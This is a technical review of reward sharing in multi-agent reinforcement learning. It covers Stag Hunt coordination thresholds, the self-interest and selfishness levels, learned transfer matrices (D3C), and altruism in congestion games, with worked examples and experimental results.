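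The agents can't specialise, however, if they run the same policy and neither can observe which of the two it is. The closest theoretical counterpart is a single population in which strategies spread if they earn more than average. *Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation* (2013) explains that Chicken produces a stable mixture in such a population. At α = 0.3 this mixture is the half-and-half equilibrium, which has a mean collective return of 4.5 instead of 5, though neither agent free-rides systematically.

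The same arithmetic works when agents have different sharing weights, because an agent's best replies depend only on its own α. Salahshour and Couzin call agents between the two thresholds in the 5, 3, 1, 0 game "conditional defectors". An agent at α = 0.3 defects against a partner at 0.5, which always cooperates, but cooperates with a selfish partner, which exploits it. When the order of the thresholds is reversed, as in the 6, 5, 2, 0 game, the agents between them are "conditional cooperators", which do whatever their partner does.

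*Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) appears to contradict this by finding that a more altruistic opponent makes cooperation more attractive when T − R is at least as large as P − S, as it is for the payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0. But this result concerns the mixed equilibrium, where each player cooperates with the probability that makes the other indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Two agents that learn separately leave that equilibrium, so the result is a poor guide to their behavior.

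### The Stag Hunt and the critical belief

In the Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium. Suppose hunting together gives each agent a reward of 2, foraging gives 1 whatever the partner does, and hunting alone gives −2. A selfish agent that expects its partner to hunt with probability p gets an average reward of 2p − 2(1 − p) from hunting and 1 from foraging, so it hunts if p is above 0.75.

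With α = 0.5, an agent that hunts alone has a training reward of −0.5, halfway between its own −2 and its partner's 1. An agent that forages while its partner hunts also gets −0.5, because it now counts the harm to the partner. If p is the agent's confidence that its partner will hunt, hunting has an expected reward of 2p − 0.5(1 − p) and foraging has one of −0.5p + (1 − p). The agent therefore hunts if p is above 0.375, which is half the threshold without sharing.

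If both agents start above their critical beliefs, both hunt, each sees the other hunting, and their confidence grows. If both start below, they forage and become more pessimistic. If one starts above and the other below, the result depends on how fast each learns. The table shows how often each case arises if the two starting beliefs are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

| Pair | Certain to end up hunting | Certain to end up foraging | Depends on the learning rule |
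|---|---|---|---|
| Both selfish | 6% | 56% | 38% |
| One at α = 0.5, one selfish | 16% | 28% | 56% |
| Both at α = 0.5 | 39% | 14% | 47% |

Foraging together remains an equilibrium in all three rows. At α = 0.5, the agents have identical training rewards in every cell, so they have no conflict of interest, but they can still get stuck foraging. A lone hunter reduces the pair's total base reward from 2 to −1, so neither agent benefits from hunting unless its partner also hunts.

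Other Stag Hunts penalize a lone hunter less. If joint hunting yields 4, foraging while the partner hunts 3, foraging together 1 and hunting alone 0, a lone hunter raises the pair's total from 2 to 3. Hunting then becomes dominant at α = 1/3, the same value that resolves Willis and colleagues' Stag Hunt. In general, equal weighting can remove the foraging equilibrium only if a lone hunter does not reduce the pair's total. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (2021) studies a game with a larger penalty, where the payoffs in the same order are 4, 3, 1 and −10. In this game, the critical belief falls from 0.92 for a selfish agent to 0.375 at α = 0.5, but mutual foraging remains an equilibrium until α reaches about 0.85.

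### Peysakhovich and Lerer's theorem

Peysakhovich and Lerer applied this reasoning to deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks represent the agents' policies. They credited work published in 2008 with showing that two agents that both maximise joint reward end up hunting together from a larger set of starting points, called the basin of attraction for hunting. They asked whether a designer who controls only one of the two agents could get the same benefit.

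A generalised Stag Hunt is a game with payoffs h > c ≥ m > g, where h is the payoff for hunting together, c for foraging while the partner hunts, m for foraging together and g for hunting alone. According to the theorem, the basin of attraction of joint hunting grows as either agent's α increases. When either agent's α exceeds some threshold, joint hunting is the only outcome learning converges to from starting beliefs strictly between 0 and 1.

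The proof first checks that sharing leaves the relevant equilibria in place. Joint hunting gives both agents their highest payoff, so no mixture of the two rewards can make an agent want to leave it. A cell in which only one agent hunts can't become an equilibrium, because the forager would always do better by joining in. It is then enough to compare the basins of the two original equilibria. Setting the values of hunting and foraging equal gives the critical belief

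p* = [(m − g) − α(c − g)] / (h + m − g − c).

Both c − g and the denominator are positive, so p* falls as α rises. It reaches zero at α = (m − g)/(c − g), where hunting becomes at least as good as foraging whatever the partner does. Changing one agent can be enough because once that agent always hunts, even a selfish partner does best by hunting too. If c = m, as in the 2, 1, 1, −2 game, the required α is 1, so the second half of the theorem applies only to an agent that ignores its own reward.

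The formula has another consequence. At α = 0.5, p* is below 0.5 in every generalised Stag Hunt, however painful it is to hunt alone, because h is greater than m. Game theorists call an equilibrium risk-dominant if it is the better bet for a player who thinks its partner equally likely to do either thing, and many models of learning and evolution end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium. Equal weighting by both agents always makes that equilibrium joint hunting. (A footnote in the paper has the inequality the wrong way round: hunting is risk-dominant when p* is below 0.5.)

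A corollary extends the theorem to two-player games with more than two actions, provided that every pair of actions forms a generalised Stag Hunt. Both players then rank the equilibria in the same order, and an agent that learns towards a better one leads its partner to do the same. The argument applies to agents that play a best reply to their current beliefs and revise those beliefs in the right direction. It does not cover policies that respond to the history of play, and it excludes mixed equilibria on the grounds that they are unstable in these games.

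### One prosocial agent, then five

Peysakhovich and Lerer first tested the theorem in the matrix game, with h = 2 and c = m = 1, and varied the penalty for hunting alone. The agents learned by policy gradient, a method that shifts probability towards actions that have led to higher rewards. Joint hunting became rarer with harsher penalties and more common with sharing. A pair with one agent at α = 0.5 did almost as well as a pair with both, although neither arrangement guaranteed a good outcome. This small gap is less surprising given the table of starting beliefs, which shows that with one prosocial agent, the result depends on the learning rule for more than half of the starting points.

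They then put five agents on networks. In each round, an agent chose one action and played it against all its neighbours. On a star network, where four outer agents connect only to a central one, making the central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that the whole group would hunt. Each outer agent plays only against the central agent, so once that agent hunts, hunting is the best choice for the others. In a fully connected network, a single prosocial agent had little influence. With a penalty of −2 and payoffs averaged over neighbours, a selfish agent needs three of its four neighbours to hunt before it is even indifferent between hunting and not hunting, so one reliable hunter isn't nearly enough.

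In the weak-link game, each of five players chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and receives A times the lowest effort in the group, minus its own effort. If A is above 1, any common effort level is an equilibrium, and the best is everyone choosing 5. Peysakhovich and Lerer ran the game 100 times per setting and found that even groups made up entirely of prosocial agents coordinated poorly on the best equilibrium, including when A was high.

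The payoffs suggest why. An agent that raises its effort by 1 benefits no one unless all four others are already putting in more effort than it is. Placing half the weight on the others' mean reward halves the agent's penalty for the extra effort, but it doesn't make the others more likely to be at a higher level. If they choose at random, all four put in an effort of 5 only about once in 1,300 rounds, so an agent that goes from 4 to 5 will almost never benefit the group.

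### The grid games and Escalation Pong

The remaining experiments used games in which agents had to learn whole policies, so no theorem applied directly. Peysakhovich and Lerer compared three kinds of agent pairs (both selfish, both at α = 0.5, and one of each) and measured the base reward of the agent the designer controlled. Three of the games took place on a 5 × 5 grid.

In the Markov Stag Hunt, an agent earns 1 for stepping on a plant. Two agents that reach the stag together earn 5 each, while an agent that meets it alone receives a penalty. The stag moves towards the nearest agent but can't catch one that keeps running. In this version of Harvest, both agents benefit from waiting for a plant to mature. Each plant lives for 20 steps on average, and the designer can vary how much of that time it spends young. In Escalation, both agents earn 1 each time they step together onto a marked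 square, which then moves. If one agent breaks the streak, the other receives a penalty proportional to the streak's length.

Escalation Pong applies the same idea to the Atari game. Both players earn 1 each time either hits the ball, and when a player misses, its opponent receives a penalty that grows with the length of the rally. The agents learned from raw pixels over 380,000 games. In the grid games, agents trained for 200,000 episodes in the Stag Hunt and Harvest and 500,000 in Escalation.

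The results broadly matched those of the matrix game, with higher risk leading to less coordination and sharing leading to more. In both Escalation games, payoffs changed smoothly with risk and sharing because agents could settle on any length of streak. In the Stag Hunt and Harvest, agents tended to coordinate either always or never. Sharing helped least in the Stag Hunt and in the riskiest settings of Harvest.

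A single prosocial agent helped in Harvest but made little difference in the Markov Stag Hunt. Peysakhovich and Lerer attribute this to what agents encounter while still acting at random. An agent moving at random in Harvest will often pick up a mature plant by accident, and even more often if its partner waits. In the Stag Hunt, the stag chases one agent and is likely to reach it while the other is elsewhere, so even a prosocial agent learns to keep away. When Peysakhovich and Lerer made the stag flee instead, the agents never learned to hunt because they almost never reached it together.

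The matrix procedure identifies the equilibria and shows which one sharing favours, but in a game with many possible policies, the basins of attraction also depend on the rewards agents earn early in training, while they still play badly. In Harvest, the time a plant spends young has no effect on the payoff at either equilibrium, yet it changes which one the agents find. The network's architecture may also matter, because it makes some policies easier to represent than others, but Peysakhovich and Lerer did not analyse it.

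They name three other limits. If any part of the game is not a Stag Hunt, sharing can create equilibria that are worse for the prosocial agent, and in a social dilemma its partner may exploit it. When agents have little influence on one another, including the partner's reward mostly adds noise and slows learning. The benefit also depends on the partner adapting. If the partner will keep foraging whatever happens, an agent does better by staying selfish.

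### Later tests

In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021) used the 2, 1 payoffs with three penalties for hunting alone. They trained selfish deep Q-learners, which estimate the value of each action and usually choose the highest, in 1,024 runs per setting. Other agents could add a gift of 10 to either action, paid from their own reward. The two columns of critical beliefs come from Peysakhovich and Lerer's formula.

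| Payoff for hunting alone | Critical belief, selfish | Critical belief, α = 0.5 | Selfish runs that ended in joint hunting | Runs with gifting that did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| −6 | 0.875 | 0.44 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| −10 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.0% | 19.0% |

The selfish runs fail more often as the critical belief rises, as the formula predicts, even though these agents hold no explicit beliefs. Wang and colleagues proposed gifting for cases where nobody can impose a prosocial reward. In a game played once, a gift lowers the giver's reward and can't affect what the partner has already chosen, so no agent gives at equilibrium and the pure equilibria stay the same. Gifts made early in training can still reduce a partner's risk from hunting. The experiments compare gifting only with no gifting, so they don't show whether it works better or worse than sharing. In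 fully connected groups, gifting raised the success rate from 7.8% to 12.1% with three agents and from 5.1% to 7.4% with four, which fits the earlier finding that groups are harder to shift toward cooperation than pairs.

*AllenAct* (2020), which describes a software framework, re-implements the Markov Stag Hunt. Over five random seeds, agents learned to hunt when the penalty for meeting the stag alone was 0.5, 1 or 2, and to collect plants when it was 3. The two agents shared most of their network, so the penalty at which they switched may not carry over to other set-ups, such as a pair of fully independent learners.

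A grid game is hard to compare with a matrix game when agents can hunt several times in an episode. *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (2024) adapts the grid Stag Hunt so that each agent gets exactly one reward, from hunting, foraging or being mauled by the stag. An agent that has received its reward freezes until the other has too. A designer could start from a version like this to check a calculated threshold against trained agents.

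Learners' attitude to risk can also shift them from one equilibrium to the other. In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), pairs of agents played a Stag Hunt on a 9 × 9 grid, with rewards of 4 each for a joint hunt, 2 for a hare and 0 for hunting the stag alone. The critical belief in that matrix is 0.5, so neither equilibrium has the larger basin. The least risk-averse agents learned to hunt the stag and had team returns near 60. The most risk-averse learned to hunt hares and had returns near 20, but they lost little when their partner behaved erratically, whereas the stag hunters' returns fell sharply. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in theory, that risk-seeking learners may favour the equilibrium with the highest payoff and risk-averse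 learners the one with the best worst case. Experiments that change the sharing weight should therefore hold the learners' attitude to risk fixed. Otherwise, researchers can't attribute a move from foraging to hunting to the shared reward.

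## Setting how much reward to share

To find how much sharing a game needs, a designer compares what an agent gives up by cooperating with what the other agents gain from it. Suppose cooperating costs an agent x and gives the other n − 1 agents y between them. If every agent keeps a share s of its own reward and splits the rest equally, the cooperator bears only sx of the cost and receives (1 − s)/(n − 1) of the others' gain. It does better by cooperating when (1 − s)y/(n − 1) is greater than sx, which means

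s < y / [y + (n − 1)x].

Because x and y usually depend on what the others do, the designer calculates this limit for every combination of the others' actions in which cooperating is costly. The smallest of these limits is the self-interest level, s*, which is the largest share agents can keep while cooperation is still every agent's best choice. For the 5, 3, 1, 0 Prisoner's Dilemma, s* = 0.6, which matches the threshold α = 0.4.

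### Why share as little as possible

Willis and colleagues look for the least sharing that works, partly because transfers may use up resources. Another reason to limit sharing is that an agent learning from a team reward in a large group can hardly detect the effect of its own actions, and may become a lazy agent that leaves the work to others. The self-interest level, s*, is also a useful description of a game. An s* of 0.9 means that the agents need to give only a little weight to one another's rewards, while an s* of 0.1 means that the incentive to defect is strong.

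Training at exactly s* would be a mistake, because an agent in the tightest case is then indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Just below s*, the gain from cooperating may still be too small for a noisy learner to detect. A designer who has calculated s* should treat it as an upper limit and try several lower values.

### The public-goods rule

In a public-goods game, each of n agents decides how much to put into a common fund. The fund grows by a factor k, which is more than 1 but less than n, and every agent then receives an equal part of it, whether or not it contributed. Each unit contributed therefore pays k/n to every agent. The contributor's base reward changes by k/n − 1, which is a loss, and each other agent's base reward rises by k/n. With a retained share of s, the contributor's training reward changes by

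s(k/n − 1) + (1 − s)k/n = k/n − s.

An agent gains by contributing when s, the share of its reward it keeps, is below k/n. For k = 2, the limit is 0.4 with 5 agents and 0.1 with 20, so agents in the larger group must give away more than 90% of their reward. A team reward, with s = 1/n, always meets this condition, but the contributor gains only 0.05 per unit contributed in the group of 20, compared with 0.2 in the group of 5. Large groups therefore have a narrow range of s between the limit and the team reward, and the incentive to contribute is weak even with a team reward.

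Cooperation can also increase in stages as s falls. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the first part of each contribution earns a higher multiplier, k₁, than the rest, k₂. Agents contribute the first part once s falls below k₁/n, and the rest once it falls below k₂/n. Suppose five agents have 1 unit each, and the multiplier is 3 for the first half-unit and 1.5 for the second. Each agent ends with 1 if nobody contributes, 2 if everyone contributes half, and 2.25 if everyone contributes everything. Agents start contributing half when s falls below 0.6 and everything when it falls below 0.3. A designer who stopped at s = 0.5 would see 80% of the possible improvement and could easily think the dilemma was solved.

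The rule assumes that nothing the agents do now affects the games they play later. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, analysed selfish learners in a public-goods game with a prosperous state and a degraded one, which have different multipliers. The more agents defect, the more likely the prosperous state is to degrade, and it recovers only if everyone contributes. They found that contributing in both states is stable without any sharing if the group is smaller than

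r_A + γ(r_A − r_B),

where r_A and r_B are the multipliers in the prosperous and degraded states, γ is the discount factor, and γ(r_A − r_B) is at least 1. With multipliers of 3 and 1.2 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 4.62. Four patient, selfish agents can therefore keep cooperating, although the one-shot rule would require s to be below 0.3 in the degraded state.

Sharing may still be useful in such a game. If everyone defects, a single agent that starts contributing cannot restore the prosperous state, so universal defection is also stable. Agents that begin there may need sharing to get out. For the prospect of later cooperation to reduce the need for sharing, the game also has to have no fixed end. Willis and colleagues note that repeating a matrix game a fixed number of times leaves s* unchanged, because the last round has no later cooperation to protect, and the same reasoning then applies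 to each earlier round.

### Equal and unequal transfers

So far every agent has kept the same share of its reward and divided the rest equally among the others. Willis and colleagues call the resulting threshold the symmetrical self-interest level. It can't be lower than 1/n in a social dilemma as they define it, because cooperating always raises the group's total reward, so each agent gains by cooperating when all n agents split that total equally.

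Equal division wastes reward when agents depend on only a few of the others. Suppose three agents stand in a ring. Defecting gives an agent 1, while cooperating gives 3 to the next agent round the ring. Under equal sharing, a cooperator receives half of what its neighbour gives away, so it gets more reward by cooperating than by defecting only if s, the fraction of reward each agent keeps, is below 0.6. If each agent instead sends everything it gives away to the one agent that can help it, s only needs to be below 0.75.

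The general self-interest level, g*, allows for such arrangements. A transfer matrix lists the fraction of its reward that each agent sends to each of the others, with the shares agents keep on the diagonal. Each row adds up to 1, so the total reward stays the same. Willis and colleagues consider all the matrices that make cooperation every agent's best choice, find the smallest share any agent keeps in each, and define g* as the largest of these values.

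A linear program, a standard method for optimising a quantity under linear constraints, can find this matrix. It maximises a number z under these conditions:

- every agent's retained share is at least z;
- every entry of the matrix lies between 0 and 1, and every row adds up to 1;
- for every agent and every combination of the others' actions, cooperating gives at least as much after transfers as defecting.

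The last condition produces n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ inequalities, which limits the method to small groups. On a laptop, Willis and colleagues' program took 0.02 seconds for 8 agents and 86 seconds for 17, with the time roughly tripling for each extra agent. (Anyone implementing the method should note that an agent's reward after transfers comes from its column of the matrix, since the rows record what agents send. The program uses the columns, but the formula in the text multiplies by the rows.)

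### What happens as the group grows

To study group size, Willis and colleagues placed agents on graphs and had each one play a two-player dilemma along its links, using the same action in every game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma version, cooperating gives a partner 3 and defecting gives the defector 1. On the ring, each agent affects only the next one. On the circular graph, each agent affects all the others, but the effect halves with each step. The symmetrical graph spreads each agent's influence evenly over the group. On the tycoon graph, one central agent plays against all the others, who play only against it. The table applies their results to groups of 5 and 20. They give the circular graph's g* only for very large groups, so its two values in the table come from applying their reasoning to these sizes.

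| Graph | s*, 5 agents | s*, 20 agents | g*, 5 agents | g*, 20 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Circular | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Symmetrical | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Tycoon | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.14 |

With equal sharing, the graph makes no difference, because the ratio of what a cooperating agent gives up to what the others gain is the same on every graph. With targeted transfers, agents on the ring can keep 75% of their reward however many others join. Agents on the circular graph need to transfer reward only to their two nearest neighbours, and g* never falls below 3/7 (about 0.43). Targeting doesn't help on the symmetrical graph, where everyone depends equally on everyone else. It doesn't help the tycoon either, because that agent must use a single reward to give each of the others a reason to cooperate.

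Equal sharing gets harder in larger groups when the total benefit of one agent's cooperation stays roughly fixed, because each recipient then gets less. This is the case in these games and in the public-goods game. Sharing need not get harder if new members add to the total benefit. For example, if cooperating costs 1 and gives 3 to every other agent, then y = 3(n − 1), and the formula at the start of this section gives s* = 0.75 for a group of any size. In most physical environments, new members reduce each recipient's share because resources such as apples are limited.

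### The selfishness level

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, had already proposed a similar measure. Each agent's payoff becomes its own payoff plus e times the total payoff of everyone, including itself. The selfishness level is the smallest e at which some outcome with the highest possible total is a pure Nash equilibrium. (They write α for e, but it is not the sharing weight.)

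The selfishness level is based on the ratio of an agent's gain to the group's loss when that agent alone deviates from an outcome with the highest total reward. The largest such ratio, among deviations that benefit the agent, is the e needed to make that outcome an equilibrium. If several outcomes share the highest total, the selfishness level is the smallest e among them. In the 5, 3, 1, 0 Prisoner's Dilemma, a defector gains 2 and the pair loses 1, so the selfishness level is 2. For the public-goods game it is (1 − k/n)/(k − 1), which for k = 2 is 0.6 with 5 agents and 0.9 with 20.

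An agent with this payoff weights its own reward by 1 + e and each other agent's reward by e, so its retained share is s = (1 + e)/(1 + ne). The table compares the two measures.

| Game | Selfishness level | Equivalent retained share | s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, 5, 3, 1, 0 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, 6, 5, 2, 0 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Stag Hunt, 4, 3, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
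| Public goods, k = 2, 5 agents | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The measures differ in the second and third games because Apt and Schäfer require only that a good equilibrium exists, while s* requires cooperation to be each agent's best choice whatever the others do. In the Stag Hunt, hunting together is already an equilibrium, so the selfishness level is 0, although selfish learners often end up foraging. The selfishness level is enough if something else, such as a shared signal or a good starting policy, leads the agents to the good equilibrium. For agents that start from random behaviour, s* is the safer measure to use.

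Apt and Schäfer show that some games have an infinite selfishness level, including a tragedy of the commons in which agents can take any amount from a shared resource. When the group is taking exactly the best total amount, an agent that takes slightly more gains a little but barely reduces the group's total reward, so the ratio of gain to loss has no upper limit. Only the retained share that amounts to a full team reward makes the exact optimum an equilibrium.

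Less sharing can still come very close. Suppose five agents draw on a resource of size 1, and each earns the amount it takes multiplied by the amount left after all five have drawn. Setting each agent's marginal training reward to zero gives the equilibrium.

| Retained share s | Total taken | Collective reward, % of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (selfish) | 0.83 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 82% |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 96% |
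| 0.2 (team reward) | 0.50 | 100% |

When actions vary by fine degrees, as in Harvest, there may be no strict threshold short of the team reward, so a designer should ask how much sharing brings the group close enough to the optimum.

### Games too complex to solve

Harvest and Cleanup have too many possible policies to list, so Willis and colleagues (2025) estimated s* by training agents. They took s* to be the largest s at which the agents' collective return matches what they achieve with a team reward. They also wanted evidence that agents would learn to cooperate even from a bad start, which would suggest that there was no selfish equilibrium left for them to get stuck in.

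They first trained a single agent in each environment and then added selfish agents one at a time, so that each agent knew how the environment worked before it had to deal with a full group. This usually produced a selfish group. They then introduced sharing and lowered s in stages, starting each stage with the policies from the previous one. For seven agents, s went from 0.77 down to 0.14, which is the team reward. Each stage lasted 9,000 episodes of 2,000 time steps. Each agent had its own network, and they ran the whole procedure with five random seeds.

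To estimate s*, they used the value of s with the highest mean collective return as the control in a one-sided Dunnett's test, which compares several groups with a single control while allowing for the number of comparisons. The estimate is the largest s whose mean return is not significantly lower than the control's, with p < 0.1 counted as significant.

The environments came from Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent tests. Commons Harvest and Clean Up are seven-agent versions of Harvest and Cleanup. The table gives the collective returns around the threshold.

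| Environment | Retained share s | Mean return | Standard deviation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest | 0.33 | 295 | 171 | 0.01 |
| Commons Harvest | 0.29 | 540 | 45 | control |
| Commons Harvest | 0.25 | 510 | 48 | 0.17 |
| Clean Up | 0.33 | 3,646 | 416 | 0 |
| Clean Up | 0.29 | 4,173 | 374 | 0.06 |
| Clean Up | 0.25 | 4,613 | 439 | control |
| Clean Up | 0.22 | 4,289 | 674 | 0.20 |

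In Commons Harvest, selfish groups of two to four agents managed the apples well, but groups of five to seven stripped the patches. Sharing restored the apples in all five runs by s = 0.29, so s* lies between 0.29 and 0.33. In Clean Up, s* lies between 0.25 and 0.29. In one recorded Clean Up group, before sharing, three agents cleaned the river at the start of an episode and left as soon as apples appeared. After training with sharing, one of the three cleaned full-time, picked no apples, and got its reward from what the others shared.

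The benchmark for full cooperation was not very high in Commons Harvest. Even the best groups of seven collected less than one agent did alone. With a team reward, all seven would have earned more if six had stood idle in a corner while the seventh followed the single-agent policy. The method therefore finds the level of sharing at which this learning algorithm stops improving, which may be some way short of the best possible outcome.

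### How far five seeds can be trusted

The Clean Up estimate depends on the choice of significance level. At the more common 0.05 level, the result at s = 0.29 would no longer be significantly worse than the control, and s* would fall between 0.29 and 0.33, the same range as in Commons Harvest. The difference in mean return between s = 0.29 and s = 0.25 is 440, only about 1.7 standard errors with five runs each. These results give little reason to conclude that Clean Up is the harder dilemma.

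With few seeds, the test also tends to miss real differences. Since the rule picks the largest s that the test fails to reject, this pushes the estimate of s* up and could lead a designer to share too little. The estimate may also be pushed down, because the control is whichever s did best, and some of its lead may be luck. Five runs are also too few to measure reliability well. If all five escape the selfish equilibrium, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence level.

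Dunnett's test assumes independent groups, but the same five runs pass through every value of s. Agents at a lower s have also trained for longer, so part of the recovery at 0.29 in Commons Harvest could come from the extra training. More seeds would not solve either problem. Willis and colleagues acknowledge that longer training or more seeds might change the estimates.

A second set of runs helps with this last problem. Willis and colleagues put the policies trained alone straight into full groups and trained them at one fixed s throughout. In both environments, selfish agents failed to cooperate, while agents at s* and agents with a team reward succeeded, and those at s* did best. Willis and colleagues suggest that the larger individual stake made it easier for agents to learn which of their actions earned reward. If that is right, sharing less can be better than a team reward even when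 transfers are free, although the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

Agents at an s slightly above the estimated range also learned to cooperate in these runs, but more slowly. They had never trained in a selfish group, so they did not have to move away from a selfish equilibrium. A designer who controls how training starts can therefore sometimes share less reward than the amount implied by s*, but agents in some runs may end up selfish.

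### Checking that the game is a dilemma

Sharing gave no improvement in the third environment, Externality Mushrooms, and the return fell slightly as s went down. Its five agents eat mushrooms. A red mushroom gives a reward of 1 to the agent that eats it, a green one gives 2 split among everyone, and a blue one gives 3 split among everyone except the eater. Orange mushrooms destroy red ones. Eating any mushroom makes more of its colour grow.

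To find out why, Willis and colleagues drew Schelling diagrams, which compare cooperators' and defectors' rewards, for all three environments. For each environment, they took one trained set of cooperating policies and one of defecting policies and ran every mixture for 225 episodes. In Commons Harvest, each additional cooperator raised the collective return, but an agent always earned more by defecting, so the game is a social dilemma by their definition.

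Clean Up also passed, despite the doubts about five-agent Cleanup, because the cooperating policies in the test did not clean full-time. Both kinds of policy cleaned the river, but the cooperators started cleaning when pollution was lower. Whether Clean Up meets the strict definition of a dilemma depends on which policies the tester labels as cooperation.

Externality Mushrooms failed because the group did best when one agent defected. The diagram also showed that even selfish agents were generally better off cooperating. Eating green mushrooms makes more of them grow, so the other agents eat more of them, and every agent gets a share of the reward from each one. This benefit arrives many steps later. Agents that started training alone and were gradually joined by others discovered it, but agents that started in a full group never did. Changing the sharing weight would not have solved this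 learning problem. When a return stays flat as s falls, it is therefore worth drawing the diagram before increasing sharing further.

### Letting the agents learn the shares

In *D3C*, Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2020) had agents adjust the transfer matrix during training to lower the price of anarchy, which is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. A value of 1 means that even the worst equilibrium is optimal.

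Their traffic example has four drivers and two routes. With two drivers on each route, everyone's journey takes 65 minutes. Adding a shortcut between the routes gives every driver a reason to use it, whatever the others do, and all four journeys then take 80 minutes. This is an example of Braess's paradox, in which an extra road slows everyone down. The price of anarchy is 80/65, or 1.23.

Calculating the price of anarchy exactly would require finding every equilibrium, so D3C looks only at the stretch between the agents' current strategies and their next learning step. For each agent, it uses the upper bound

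1 + Δt × max(0, rate of change of log loss + squared gradient / (μ × loss)).

Here loss is the agent's cost after sharing, Δt is the size of the learning step, the gradient measures how strongly the agent's own strategy affects its loss, and μ is a constant the designer chooses. Each agent changes its row of the matrix to reduce this bound. In practice, it keeps its weights while its losses are falling and changes them when its losses rise, much like the win-stay, lose-shift strategy in repeated games.

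Reinforcement-learning agents can't calculate these derivatives, so they have to experiment. An agent starts with 99% of the weight on its own reward. It shifts its weights slightly in a random direction, trains with the new weights for a random number of steps and compares its average return with that of the previous trial. If the return has fallen, the agent moves its weights the opposite way. It needs nothing from the other agents except their rewards.

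In the traffic network, D3C brought journey times close to the optimum. In a ten-player Prisoner's Dilemma, it reduced the price of anarchy from 1.11 to 1 across 1,000 runs. Agents in Coins approached the returns of agents trained on a team reward but did not always maintain them. In one run they learned to cooperate, went back to taking each other's coins as their weights swung towards their own rewards, and then cooperated again. Gemp and colleagues saw similar swings with many settings of the algorithm.

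In five-agent Cleanup, D3C divided the work more evenly than a team reward did. With the team reward, two agents always ended up cleaning and three collecting apples, whereas D3C agents took turns and all earned something. D3C agents also earned a higher collective return than selfish agents, but Willis and colleagues note that D3C did not match fully cooperative agents in the learning environments.

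They also point out that a price of anarchy of 1 doesn't guarantee a good result. If two agents earn 1 for choosing the same action and nothing otherwise, both pure equilibria are optimal, but the agents can still fail to match. D3C also does not search for the least sharing. It has an optional penalty for moving away from selfishness, but Gemp and colleagues set this to zero in every experiment except Coins. In a Prisoner's Dilemma run that they show in detail, the agents ended up minimising their average loss, which is a team reward. D3C is therefore an option when nobody can estimate s* in advance, but its final weights are not an estimate of s*.

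### When more sharing makes equilibria worse

In a social dilemma as Willis and colleagues define it, cooperating raises the group's total reward whatever the others do, so sharing more than s* requires does not remove the cooperative equilibrium. In games where cooperating does not always raise the total, extra sharing can create bad equilibria that selfish agents would avoid.

An example with two drivers can show how. Each has a short road that takes 2 minutes, or 4 if both drivers use it. Each can instead take a detour, which runs along the other driver's short road and then adds 3 minutes. The table gives their journey times.

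| | Driver 2 takes the short road | Driver 2 takes the detour |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1 takes the short road** | 2, 2 | 4, 7 |
| **Driver 1 takes the detour** | 7, 4 | 5, 5 |

Selfish drivers always prefer their short roads, so both journeys take 2 minutes. Now suppose both drivers start on their detours, where each journey takes 5 minutes, and share a team reward. A driver that switches to its short road saves itself 1 minute but adds 2 minutes to the other's journey, so neither switches. This equilibrium exists when s is below 2/3, and its total travel time is 2.5 times the optimum.

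Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, explain the general pattern in a similar way. One agent's move can affect many others, and an altruistic agent that takes them into account is more reluctant to move. More outcomes then become stable, which can make the worst equilibrium worse even as the best one improves. They report a result that Caragiannis and colleagues proved in 2010 for atomic congestion games, in which a finite number of players choose resources that become slower with each extra user. If delays grow linearly and each player puts a weight a on every other player's cost and 1 on its own, the highest possible price of anarchy is

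(5 + 4a)/(2 + a).

This worst-case ratio rises from 2.5 for selfish players to 3 for players that weigh everyone equally. Over the same range, Chen and colleagues' upper bound on the price of stability, which compares the best equilibrium with the optimum, falls from 2 to 1. The next table shows how the worst case changes in four classes of game.

| Class of game | a = 0 | a = 0.5 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
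| Linear congestion games | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
| Linear congestion games where each player picks one resource from the same list | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1 |
| Games where n users split the cost of a facility | n | 2n | no limit |
| Utility games, where players' chosen resources overlap in value | 2 | 2 | 2 |

These figures are worst cases over every game in a class, so they don't predict the outcome of any particular game. But they show that whether more sharing raises or lowers the risk depends on the game's structure.

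However, *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* reports Chen and Kempe's 2008 finding that when there are so many drivers that each adds a negligible amount of congestion, the price of anarchy falls as drivers become more altruistic. Suppose one road always takes 60 minutes, while another takes 60 minutes multiplied by the fraction of drivers using it. Selfish drivers all choose the second road and take 60 minutes. If drivers count the delay they cause others half as much as their own, two-thirds choose the second road and the average falls to 46.7 minutes. If they count both equally, half choose it and the average is 45 minutes, the best possible.

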